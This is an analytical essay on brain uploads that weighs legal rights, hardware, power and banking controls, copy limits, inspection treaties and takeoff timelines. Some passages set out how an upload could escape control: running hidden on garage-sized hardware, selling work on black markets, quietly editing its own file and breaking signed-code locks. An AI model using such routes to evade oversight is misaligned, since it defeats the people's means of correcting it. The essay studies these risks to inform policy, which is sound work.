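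An upload might not own its inventions and writings. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021) notes that the US Copyright Office registers only works created by a human being, and that a court in Shenzhen gave the rights in an AI's stories to Tencent, the company behind the AI. It also warns about the contract a person signs before the scan. Californian courts can refuse to enforce a standard-form contract that is too one-sided, but a judge who doesn't regard the upload as a person may not count its mistreatment as a reason to refuse.

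Denying rights to uploads therefore hinders a single upload seeking power on its own, because it has to rely on people whose promises it can't enforce. Denying rights does much less to restrain a firm or state that owns uploads. A company could run a million of them as property, keep everything they earned, and switch off any that complained. Granting full rights risks helping uploads gain power themselves. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions the worry that personhood would let AI systems accumulate resources lawfully, and copies of an upload could lawfully pool their earnings too.

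On the bundle theory, lawmakers can grant an upload some rights and withhold others. They could let it sue over cruelty, or own a small retirement fund, without giving it a vote. A blanket ban on personhood makes such compromises harder.

### Chips, power and bank accounts

An early upload would be easy to switch off. The sceptical memo's central estimate is that it would need 20,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and if cooling and networking double that, the upload would use about 28 megawatts, as much as roughly 23,000 American homes, so the data centre's owner, the power company and the government would all know where it was.

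If engineers cut the computing an upload needs by a factor of a thousand, a single upload could run on 20 chips and 28 kilowatts, which would fit in a garage. An army of half a million would still need 10 million chips and 14 gigawatts. As uploads became more efficient, control over hardware would therefore stop helping to find one fugitive well before it stopped helping to find an army.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the machines that print the finest circuits. A government able to stop those deliveries could limit how many uploads the world can run a few years later, but this wouldn't affect chips that people already own.

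Banks can also refuse customers they can't identify, or freeze an account when a court orders it. Cryptocurrency weakens this control, since anyone with the secret key can spend the money, whether or not a court considers them a person. An upload would still have to find someone willing to sell it computing or electricity for cryptocurrency.

Politicians have already begun to regulate some of these inputs. American states had enacted 28 laws on data centres and 109 on AI by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

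### How slowly do organisations change?

Even if an upload is legal and cheap, somebody has to decide to use it. A hospital, for example, has to approve the supplier, negotiate a contract, work out who is liable for mistakes, and persuade its staff to trust the results. Professional licences add another delay, because regulators normally issue them to people.

The best-known evidence for long delays comes from electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

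David argues that factory owners had to do more than buy motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, often on several floors. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest. The bigger savings came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners with sound old factories had little reason to rebuild them.

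Worldwide, the delays have been longer. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

Uploads could spread much faster than electric motors, because an upload could do a remote employee's job using the same email and software, whereas a motor replaced part of a building. New firms staffed by uploads could also take customers from old firms without waiting for them to reorganise. The 45-year average includes many poor countries that adopted each technology late, so it is little help in estimating how fast the richest country or firm could use uploads to gain power. These studies are good evidence that wages and working life would change unevenly around the world,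 but much weaker evidence that a determined government would take decades to use uploads.

### Work that has to run at human pace

Physical work puts a firmer limit on speed. Let *h* be the share of a project's time that has to run at its present pace, and let *s* be how many times faster uploads do the rest. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Work that must run at human pace limits how much uploads can speed up a project, a constraint computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work must run at human pace and uploads do the rest five times as fast, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If they do the rest a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, and even with unlimited speed it goes only ten times as fast.

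Chip factories matter because uploads need chips to multiply. The figures below are illustrative and assume a factory that takes four years to plan and build.

| Stage | Months at present | With uploads at a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | 12 | 0.1 |
| Permits | 6 | 6 |
| Construction | 20 | 20 |
| Installing machines and test production | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 48 | 36.1 |

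Here *h* is 0.75, so even infinitely fast planners could finish the factory only a third faster. The thinking takes less than four days, but the remaining work still takes three years.

But *h* can change. If the government waived the permits, the total would fall to about 30 months. If crews then worked round the clock and better planning halved the time for construction, installation and testing, it would fall to about 15 months, or 3.2 times faster than now. Further savings would be harder. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months passing through the hundreds of steps in a modern factory, so each full round of test production takes about that long. Faster thinkers might learn more from each round and need fewer of them, but they would still have to wait for each round to finish.

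The formula also applies only to the time one project takes. Copies of an upload could plan a hundred chip factories at once, and all hundred could open in the same month if there were enough builders, cranes and printing machines. Uploads would then get a hundred times as many chips as one factory would provide, after the same wait.

Experiments vary in the same way. Neurons in a dish may take three months to mature, but a laboratory could grow a million dishes in parallel. Research on the upload's own software has an *h* close to zero, except for any steps that must happen outside the computer. Physical limits would therefore barely slow a program that becomes more efficient on chips its owner already has.

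### When institutions move within days

Governments usually act slowly, but they can act quickly in emergencies. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States within two days of taking office in March 1933, and Congress passed a law approving it three days later. In May 1940 the British Parliament passed a law in one day giving ministers power over all persons and property in the country. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars about two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor and converted their factories to make tanks, aircraft and engines. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers cleared thousands of civilian flights from American skies in a few hours.

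In each case, people could see the danger, roughly agreed on how to respond, and already had the officials or factories to do so. The air traffic controllers had radios and knew where the planes were. A government facing uploads might have none of these advantages. An upload quietly gaining influence would look like a successful software company, and its customers would tell the government to leave it alone.

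Without an agreed emergency, lawmakers have recently made little progress on broad AI rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), Congress has stalled on federal rules, while states have retreated from broad laws to narrower ones on matters such as children's use of chatbots. But legislators can also act early. Idaho's personhood bill went from its first hearing to the governor's signature in 36 days, although its sponsor conceded that nobody in the state was asking for the rights she wanted to prevent.

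Roosevelt's two days would be ten days for an upload running at five times human speed, and five and a half years for one running at a thousand times human speed. A response that is quick by human standards may therefore be quick enough for the first uploads but far too late for much faster ones.

### Ways round a ban

A small state might attract uploads that other countries had banned. It could recognise them as persons, or promise to ask their owners no questions, in return for taxes and jobs. It would need chips and electricity to run them, so countries that control the chip supply could make this difficult. They would have less influence over a rich state with its own factories and power stations.

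Bans can also fail at home, because removing legal competition would make the illicit copying that Hanson feared more profitable. If an hour of an upload's time costs $40 in hardware and customers will pay $190, one illegal upload working day and night would earn about $1.3 million a year above its costs. The remote work it sold would look like a person's. If the hardware cost $40,000 an hour, though, a hidden upload would lose money on every customer. Black markets would therefore appear only after uploads became cheap, at about the time their hardware could fit in a garage.

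The strongest objection to a ban is that countries may adopt uploads because they fear their rivals. American AI policy offers a parallel. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump considers state regulation too risky in the race with China, and that he ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws. But states passed new laws, and six months later the White House had given no sign of taking any of them to court. Fear of a rival can weaken rules without removing them. It would probably affect rules on uploads more than rules on chatbots, because a military that expects its enemy to have half a million tireless analysts will want its own.

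### When does delay protect people?

A slow institution protects people when it controls something the upload needs. If a data centre needs a permit and the planning office takes two years to issue one, the upload's owner has to wait. But delay helps an upload that already has its computers. If the number of uploads doubles every six months because their software keeps improving, a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will face sixteen times as many uploads as when the debate began.

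The input also has to be hard to replace. An upload that is refused an account at one bank can go to another, but all advanced chip factories depend on the same lithography machines. Someone must also be willing to withhold the input. A power company can cut off a data centre in a minute, but its managers may not dare once hospitals, courts and the power grid depend on the uploads inside. Each year that people rely on uploads without incident makes cutting them off more disruptive.

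Officials would therefore gain most by slowing purchases and permits early, while speeding up their own decisions. They could, for example, agree in advance who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and for how long. This emergency power also has to expire, because the office holding it could use it to take control of the uploads.

### Votes and copies

If every upload had a vote, a candidate could gain votes by copying uploads who support them. Liebman mentions the risk that AI systems controlled by companies or governments could skew elections if allowed to vote. One possible rule is that all uploads of a person share that person's one vote, including with the original person if still alive. A thousand copies might each have a thousandth of a vote, or elect a representative to cast the whole vote.

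Giving all copies of one person a single shared vote would remove the incentive to make copies before an election. The rule would need a reliable record of who descended from whom, and it would have to cover even heavily edited copies, or a small edit could create a new voter. The difficulty is fairness. If, as Hanson suggested, most uploads were copies of the first few dozen people scanned, a billion workers might have forty votes between them. Copies that separated fifty years ago could have different jobs, spouses and opinions, and they would reasonably resent sharing one ballot. A society that gave its workforce so little say could expect more strikes and revolts.

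Lawmakers might give long-separated copies larger shares of a vote, perhaps after a set number of calendar years, not subjective years, so that running faster would bring no advantage. They should set the rule before copies are numerous, because afterwards the copies would have to vote on their own voting rights. Voting rules would not limit what uploads could achieve through money, advice or control of the army.

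### Limits on copying

A direct limit on copies could slow the fall in wages and prevent mass evictions. One version would require anyone who starts a copy to pay in advance for its slow retirement. The $7,000 fund calculated earlier would add little to the cost of a copy that works for years.

A limit only on the number of uploads would be easy to avoid, because one upload running ten times faster can do the work of ten. Regulators would have to limit the total computing power uploads use and distinguish a stored backup from a copy waiting to work. A tax, which Hanson preferred to a ban, is more flexible than a cap, but collectors would have to measure upload work just as accurately, and a high tax would encourage a black market, as a cap would.

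### Inspection treaties

States that feared each other's uploads might agree to limits and let inspectors check compliance. Shulman's joint teams of loyal copies could carry out the inspections, but humans could do much of the early work by counting chips, reading electricity meters and looking for heat from undeclared data centres.

Inspections can fail. Before 1991, international inspectors in Iraq visited the sites that the government had declared and missed a large secret nuclear weapons programme. A limit on chips could also weaken over time in a way that a limit on uranium doesn't, because better software could let the same permitted chips run a thousand times as many uploads. A treaty that limits hardware would therefore need regular revision, or a limit low enough to remain safe after large gains in efficiency, and the states with the best software would have the least reason to agree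 to either.

### Licences for hardware and for edits

A licence for large computers is the simplest of these rules to enforce. If owners had to register any cluster of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, regulators would find every early upload, because each would need far more than that. They would miss uploads that needed only 20 chips, so the licence would mainly help them learn about the first projects and later monitor large populations of uploads.

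Licences could also create privilege. The December issue of *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of a non-profit that works on brain emulation, describes a paper by Linssen and Koene. They warn of tiers of emulation in which how well and how fast somebody thinks depends on money. An expensive licence for fast hardware would create such tiers by law.

Licensing edits would address self-modification directly. An independent team would test each edit before an owner could use it, as regulators require for a new drug. Linssen and Koene propose judging emulations by a combination of tests covering neural activity, behaviour, memory, skills and individual traits. Inspectors could run such tests before and after an edit to see whether the person had changed. A subjective year of testing would take about ten weeks at five times human speed. A company could tolerate that delay, but it would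 be strongly tempted to cheat if a rival didn't wait.

Limits on self-modification would be hard to enforce, because an upload could change a few numbers in its own 2-petabyte file overnight and easily hide the edit. Regulators could require chips that run only programs with an approved digital signature, as game consoles do. But hobbyists have broken the locks on many consoles, and an upload would have more motive and perhaps more time. Even if the lock held, whoever kept the signing key could decide which minds were allowed to change, so it would be dangerous to leave the key with a single government office. Requiring several independent bodies to sign each edit would make abuse harder, but an urgent repair to a damaged mind would have to wait until all of them agreed.

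## How long would the change take?

Published estimates of how fast uploads would change the world range from minutes to centuries, partly because writers are timing different things. The process has four stages, and the speed of each depends on different factors.

1. **The first sane upload becomes cheaper than a skilled worker.** This takes as long as chip prices and human engineers need, because the upload is too expensive to do much of the research itself.
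2. **Cheap uploads make large improvements to themselves.** Work on software runs at the upload's speed, so faster uploads finish it sooner.
3. **The improved uploads, or their owner, gain control of money and hardware.** Sales, contracts and chip factories mostly run at the world's pace, although a state can take over existing data centres quickly.
4. **That control changes institutions.** Voters, courts and armies also run at the world's pace, except where someone uses force.

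Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, expects that a race to write software would end almost at once, because both sides would run their uploads at top speed. He also expects the world to seem stable to very fast uploads. Even if the economy doubled every week, each doubling might feel to them like a thousand years or more. For a week to feel like a thousand years, an upload would have to run at about 52,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, it would feel like five weeks.

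### What the published estimates measure

Shulman gives some of the shortest times. In a comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he describes a state's loyal copies setting up new infrastructure within days and then extending their control to the rest of the planet. This covers the third and fourth stages, and it assumes that the state already has a large share of the world's computers. Shulman credits the copies with billions of person-years of work, but a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human, would need a calendar year to complete even one billion of them.

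His estimate of a month concerns the second stage. He asked Hanson whether a million such copies couldn't write an AI more intelligent than any human in that time. The copies would be building a new program instead of editing themselves, so they would avoid the slow work of testing changes to their own minds. He also imagined automated nanotechnology factories, which nobody has built, that might double their capacity in well under a week.

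Hanson's "months or years" covers regulatory approval, learning how to sell uploads, and persuading people to reorganise their work around them, so it belongs mostly to the third stage. In *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson (2023) expects the whole transition to last less than a decade, but he assumes that emulations are already affordable, so his estimate leaves out the first stage.

Bostrom's well-known categories describe the step from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, roughly the second stage. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, gives them, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Which of them happens depends on a ratio:

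rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

One formula for how fast a system becomes more intelligent divides optimization power, the effort going into improving it, by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. The formula can't be used to estimate dates without values for both.

A fast takeoff is hard to reconcile with careful editing. An upload that tested each of ten successive edits for a subjective year would have to run about 3,650 times faster than a person to finish in a day, and more than 500,000 times faster to finish in ten minutes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects more generally that scientific and engineering projects don't happen in hours or days. Very fast minds might change that for pure software projects, but early uploads would probably run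 at no more than five times human speed.

According to the sceptical memo, making the first upload with superintelligent help would take about six months at best, and more realistically over twelve. All four stages would come after that, and AI might have transformed society by then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months.

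### Hanson's forecast from past growth

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on how uploads work. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he divides human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady rate of economic growth.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 7 |
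| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Growth became about 250 times faster when farming began and about 60 times faster with industry. If the next jump is of similar size, he says, the economy will soon double every one to four weeks. If the change is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution was, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the time growth first noticeably departs from its trend, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

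The division doesn't quite give these figures, because fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The shorter figures seem to come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial economy is still speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. Applying the earlier jumps in growth rate to that number gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

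Hanson thinks uploads could cause such a jump because labour is the scarcest input. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, according to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a later post restating his argument. But more machines are of little use without more workers, and people take decades to raise and train. If factories could make workers too, the economy could keep growing just by producing more of everything. Economists call this an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. This growth doesn't require any upload to become more intelligent, so Hanson expects it to come before an intelligence explosion.

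AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* supports part of this reasoning. It says that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, but that machines able to replace human labour might remove this limit. Whether doubling times could then fall to a month is less clear. Hanson's article says that making workers on demand could easily double or quadruple growth, which would cut a 15-year doubling time only to between four and eight years. He attributes the rest of the speedup to cheaper computing and faster innovation, but doesn't calculate their effects. An economy of uploads that doubled every month would need to double its supply of computing every month too. Even with permits waived and crews working round the clock, the chip factory in the last section took about 15 months to build.

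The historical pattern is weak evidence for a particular speed. Three eras supply only two jumps between human economies, and the early data are sparse. Only two of the 54 points in Hanson's series are earlier than 10,000 BC. One is a population estimate based on genetic evidence, and the other is an estimate from 1984. His other model, which adds four growth curves together, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and it gives a next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

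The preferred model's dates have also been unreliable. If the industrial era had lasted as many doublings as either of the two eras before it, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Growth has not been speeding up as the model implies, either. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that has taken longer still.

That list of doublings looks more like continuous acceleration than a jump between two steady rates. The first one after AD 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* had fitted a smooth curve of this kind. Under his model, an economy as large as the one in 1820 had only about a 10% chance, so he thinks growth may well come in bursts. But he also describes the data as "so bad" that elaborate mathematics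 may add little to ordinary argument.

The same commenter points out that Hanson's logic need not stop at one jump. He says another revolution could follow within days and bring doubling times of seconds, but both figures are too fast. If the economy doubled every two weeks, ten doublings would take about five months, and another 60- to 250-fold jump in the growth rate would cut the doubling time to between one and six hours. No physical economy could plausibly grow that fast, which is a reason to doubt that future jumps must be as large as past ones.

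Hanson is more cautious than some of his numbers imply, writing in his abstract only that history "weakly suggests" a new era with doubling times measured in days. He does show that steady economic growth of 3% or 4% a year is recent and could change again. But a planner can't use his argument to determine whether to expect a doubling in two weeks or in four years.

### A worked calendar

The calendar below starts on the day the first sane upload runs and adds up the durations of the four stages. Most of these durations are assumptions, chosen to show how the total depends on them.

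| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheaper than a skilled worker | 8 months (assumed) | 3.8 years (assumed) | 17 years (past trend in memory) |
| 2. Large self-made gains | 37 days (assumed) | 2 years (assumed) | 10 years (assumed) |
| 3. Control of money and hardware | 1 month (assumed) | 3.2 years (illustrative factory timetable) | 8 years (assumed) |
| 4. Changed institutions | 1 month (assumed) | 4 years (assumed) | 20 years (spread of electric motors) |
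| **Total** | **11 months** | **13 years** | **55 years** |
| Longest stage | 1 | 4, narrowly | 4 |

Stage 1 requires a 200-fold fall in cost in the memo's central estimate, or about 7.6 halvings. The fast case assumes one halving a month, and the middle case assumes one every six months. The slow case uses the past growth rate of supercomputer memory.

In stage 2, all three cases assume ten edits made one after another, each tested for a subjective year. The uploads run at a hundred times human speed in the fast case, five times in the middle case and human speed in the slow case.

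*Stage 3.* In the fast case, a government takes over existing data centres. In the middle case, the uploads' owner waits for one new chip factory, on the last section's timetable with planning done at five times human speed. In the slow case, the owner needs two factories, built one after the other at today's pace of four years each.

In stage 4, the fast case is a seizure of power. The middle case is one four-year term of government, and the slow case is the two decades electric motors took to spread through American factories.

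The fast case is the least well supported. Chips won't become 200 times cheaper in eight months, so nearly all the saving would have to come from software. A 200-fold cut in memory would leave too little to store individual synapses, so the engineers would have to replace whole brain circuits before they had any cheap uploads to help them.

Self-improvement takes less than a fifth of the total time in every column, though writers argue about it more than about any other stage. The share is small partly because the estimates are based on ten edits. With fifty edits, self-improvement would take ten years in the middle case and become the longest stage.

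### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one thing in each row.

| Change to the middle case | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| Uploads run at 100 times human speed | 11 years |
| Uploads run at human speed | 22 years |
| The first upload already costs less than a worker | 9 years |
| Costs fall only as fast as memory has improved | 26 years |
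| A state takes over existing chips | 10 years |
| A seizure of power changes institutions in a month | 9 years |
| Institutions take 20 years to change | 29 years |
| No edits are needed | 11 years |

Making uploads twenty times faster saves only about two years, because most of the time is spent on things they can't speed up. Slowing them to human speed adds nine years. So the timeline depends much more on whether early uploads can run at several times human speed than on whether later ones reach a hundred or a million times human speed.

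Estimates of how long the change would take depend most on the cost of running an upload and the response of institutions. If one person expects costs to follow the past trend in memory and another expects the first upload to be cheap to run, their estimates will differ by 17 years even if they agree about everything else. Shulman and Hanson disagree mainly about the third and fourth stages. Shulman imagines a state that already owns the computers and is willing to use force, while Hanson imagines firms that have to find customers.

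In the last row, uploads change the world because they are cheap and numerous, without editing themselves. The change comes sooner because it skips the second stage. Wages could therefore collapse, and how to respond could become the deciding issue in elections, before anyone had tested a tenth edit.

Adding the stages together also assumes that each one starts only when the last has finished. Investors who saw the first upload might start building chip factories at once. In the middle case, the factories would then be ready before the uploads had finished improving themselves, and the total would fall to about ten years. Changing several assumptions together has a larger effect. If the first upload is cheap, a state takes over existing chips, and it then seizes power, the total falls from 13 years to a little over two, almost all of it spent testing edits.

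### Would there be years of warning?

In "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Miller argues that the world would see uploads coming. Firms and rich individuals would build the first one at a loss, for prestige and a place in history. He imagines a group that spends $300 million renting computers. It would need them for only about a thousand hours to prove that its upload works, so it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware.

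At the memo's prices, the demonstration would cost even less than Miller supposed. Running 20,000 chips for a thousand hours at $2 per chip-hour would cost $40 million, not counting the scan or the research behind it. The warning would then last throughout the first stage of the calendar, which takes eight months, 3.8 years or 17 years, depending on how fast costs fall.

Miller's scenario works if computing power is the last requirement to be met. Somebody then runs the first upload as soon as the hardware is barely good enough, so it is slow and expensive. If the last missing piece is the rules by which neurons learn, computers keep improving while biologists search for those rules, and the first complete upload may be cheap from the start. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected good enough computers and scanners within a few decades but thought the models of brain cells might take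 longer, which would favour a sudden start.

Spare hardware of this kind is called a hardware overhang. *Superintelligence 27* notes that a larger overhang would make an intelligence explosion faster, leave less opportunity to respond, and give small projects a better chance. Emulations might have less of an overhang than other AI if they use computing less efficiently. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* doubts that AI would have much of an overhang, because a project that could gain from cheap hardware would already be using it before its system reached human level. This is a good point about AI that improves gradually as it gets more computing, but it applies less well to an emulation that lacks its learning rules, since more chips wouldn't supply them.

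The date of the first upload therefore affects how much warning people would get. Schons guessed that a human emulation might come by the late 2040s. If computer memory keeps improving at its past rate, it will be about a thousand times better in 2048 than in 2026. If prices fell by the same factor, an hour of an upload's thought would cost about $40 from the first day, and Miller's years of expensive uploads would never happen. An upload made within the next few years, with help from advanced AI, would be expensive at first, but the same AI could look for ways to make it cheaper.

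Even if the change started suddenly, the preparations for it would be visible. Researchers would probably emulate a mouse first. Schons guesses that a mouse emulation could come a decade or more before a human one, though with superintelligent help the gap might be a few months. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and a few thousand workers, by the memo's estimate. The world now makes a few hundred suitable microscopes a year. A government could classify such a project, but the project's suppliers and foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing.

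A warning could also attract spending that shortens the time left to prepare. Yudkowsky remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity", using FOOM to mean a sudden intelligence explosion. If the government spending that Miller expected made costs halve every six months, instead of following the past trend for computer memory, people who thought they had 17 years to prepare would have less than four.
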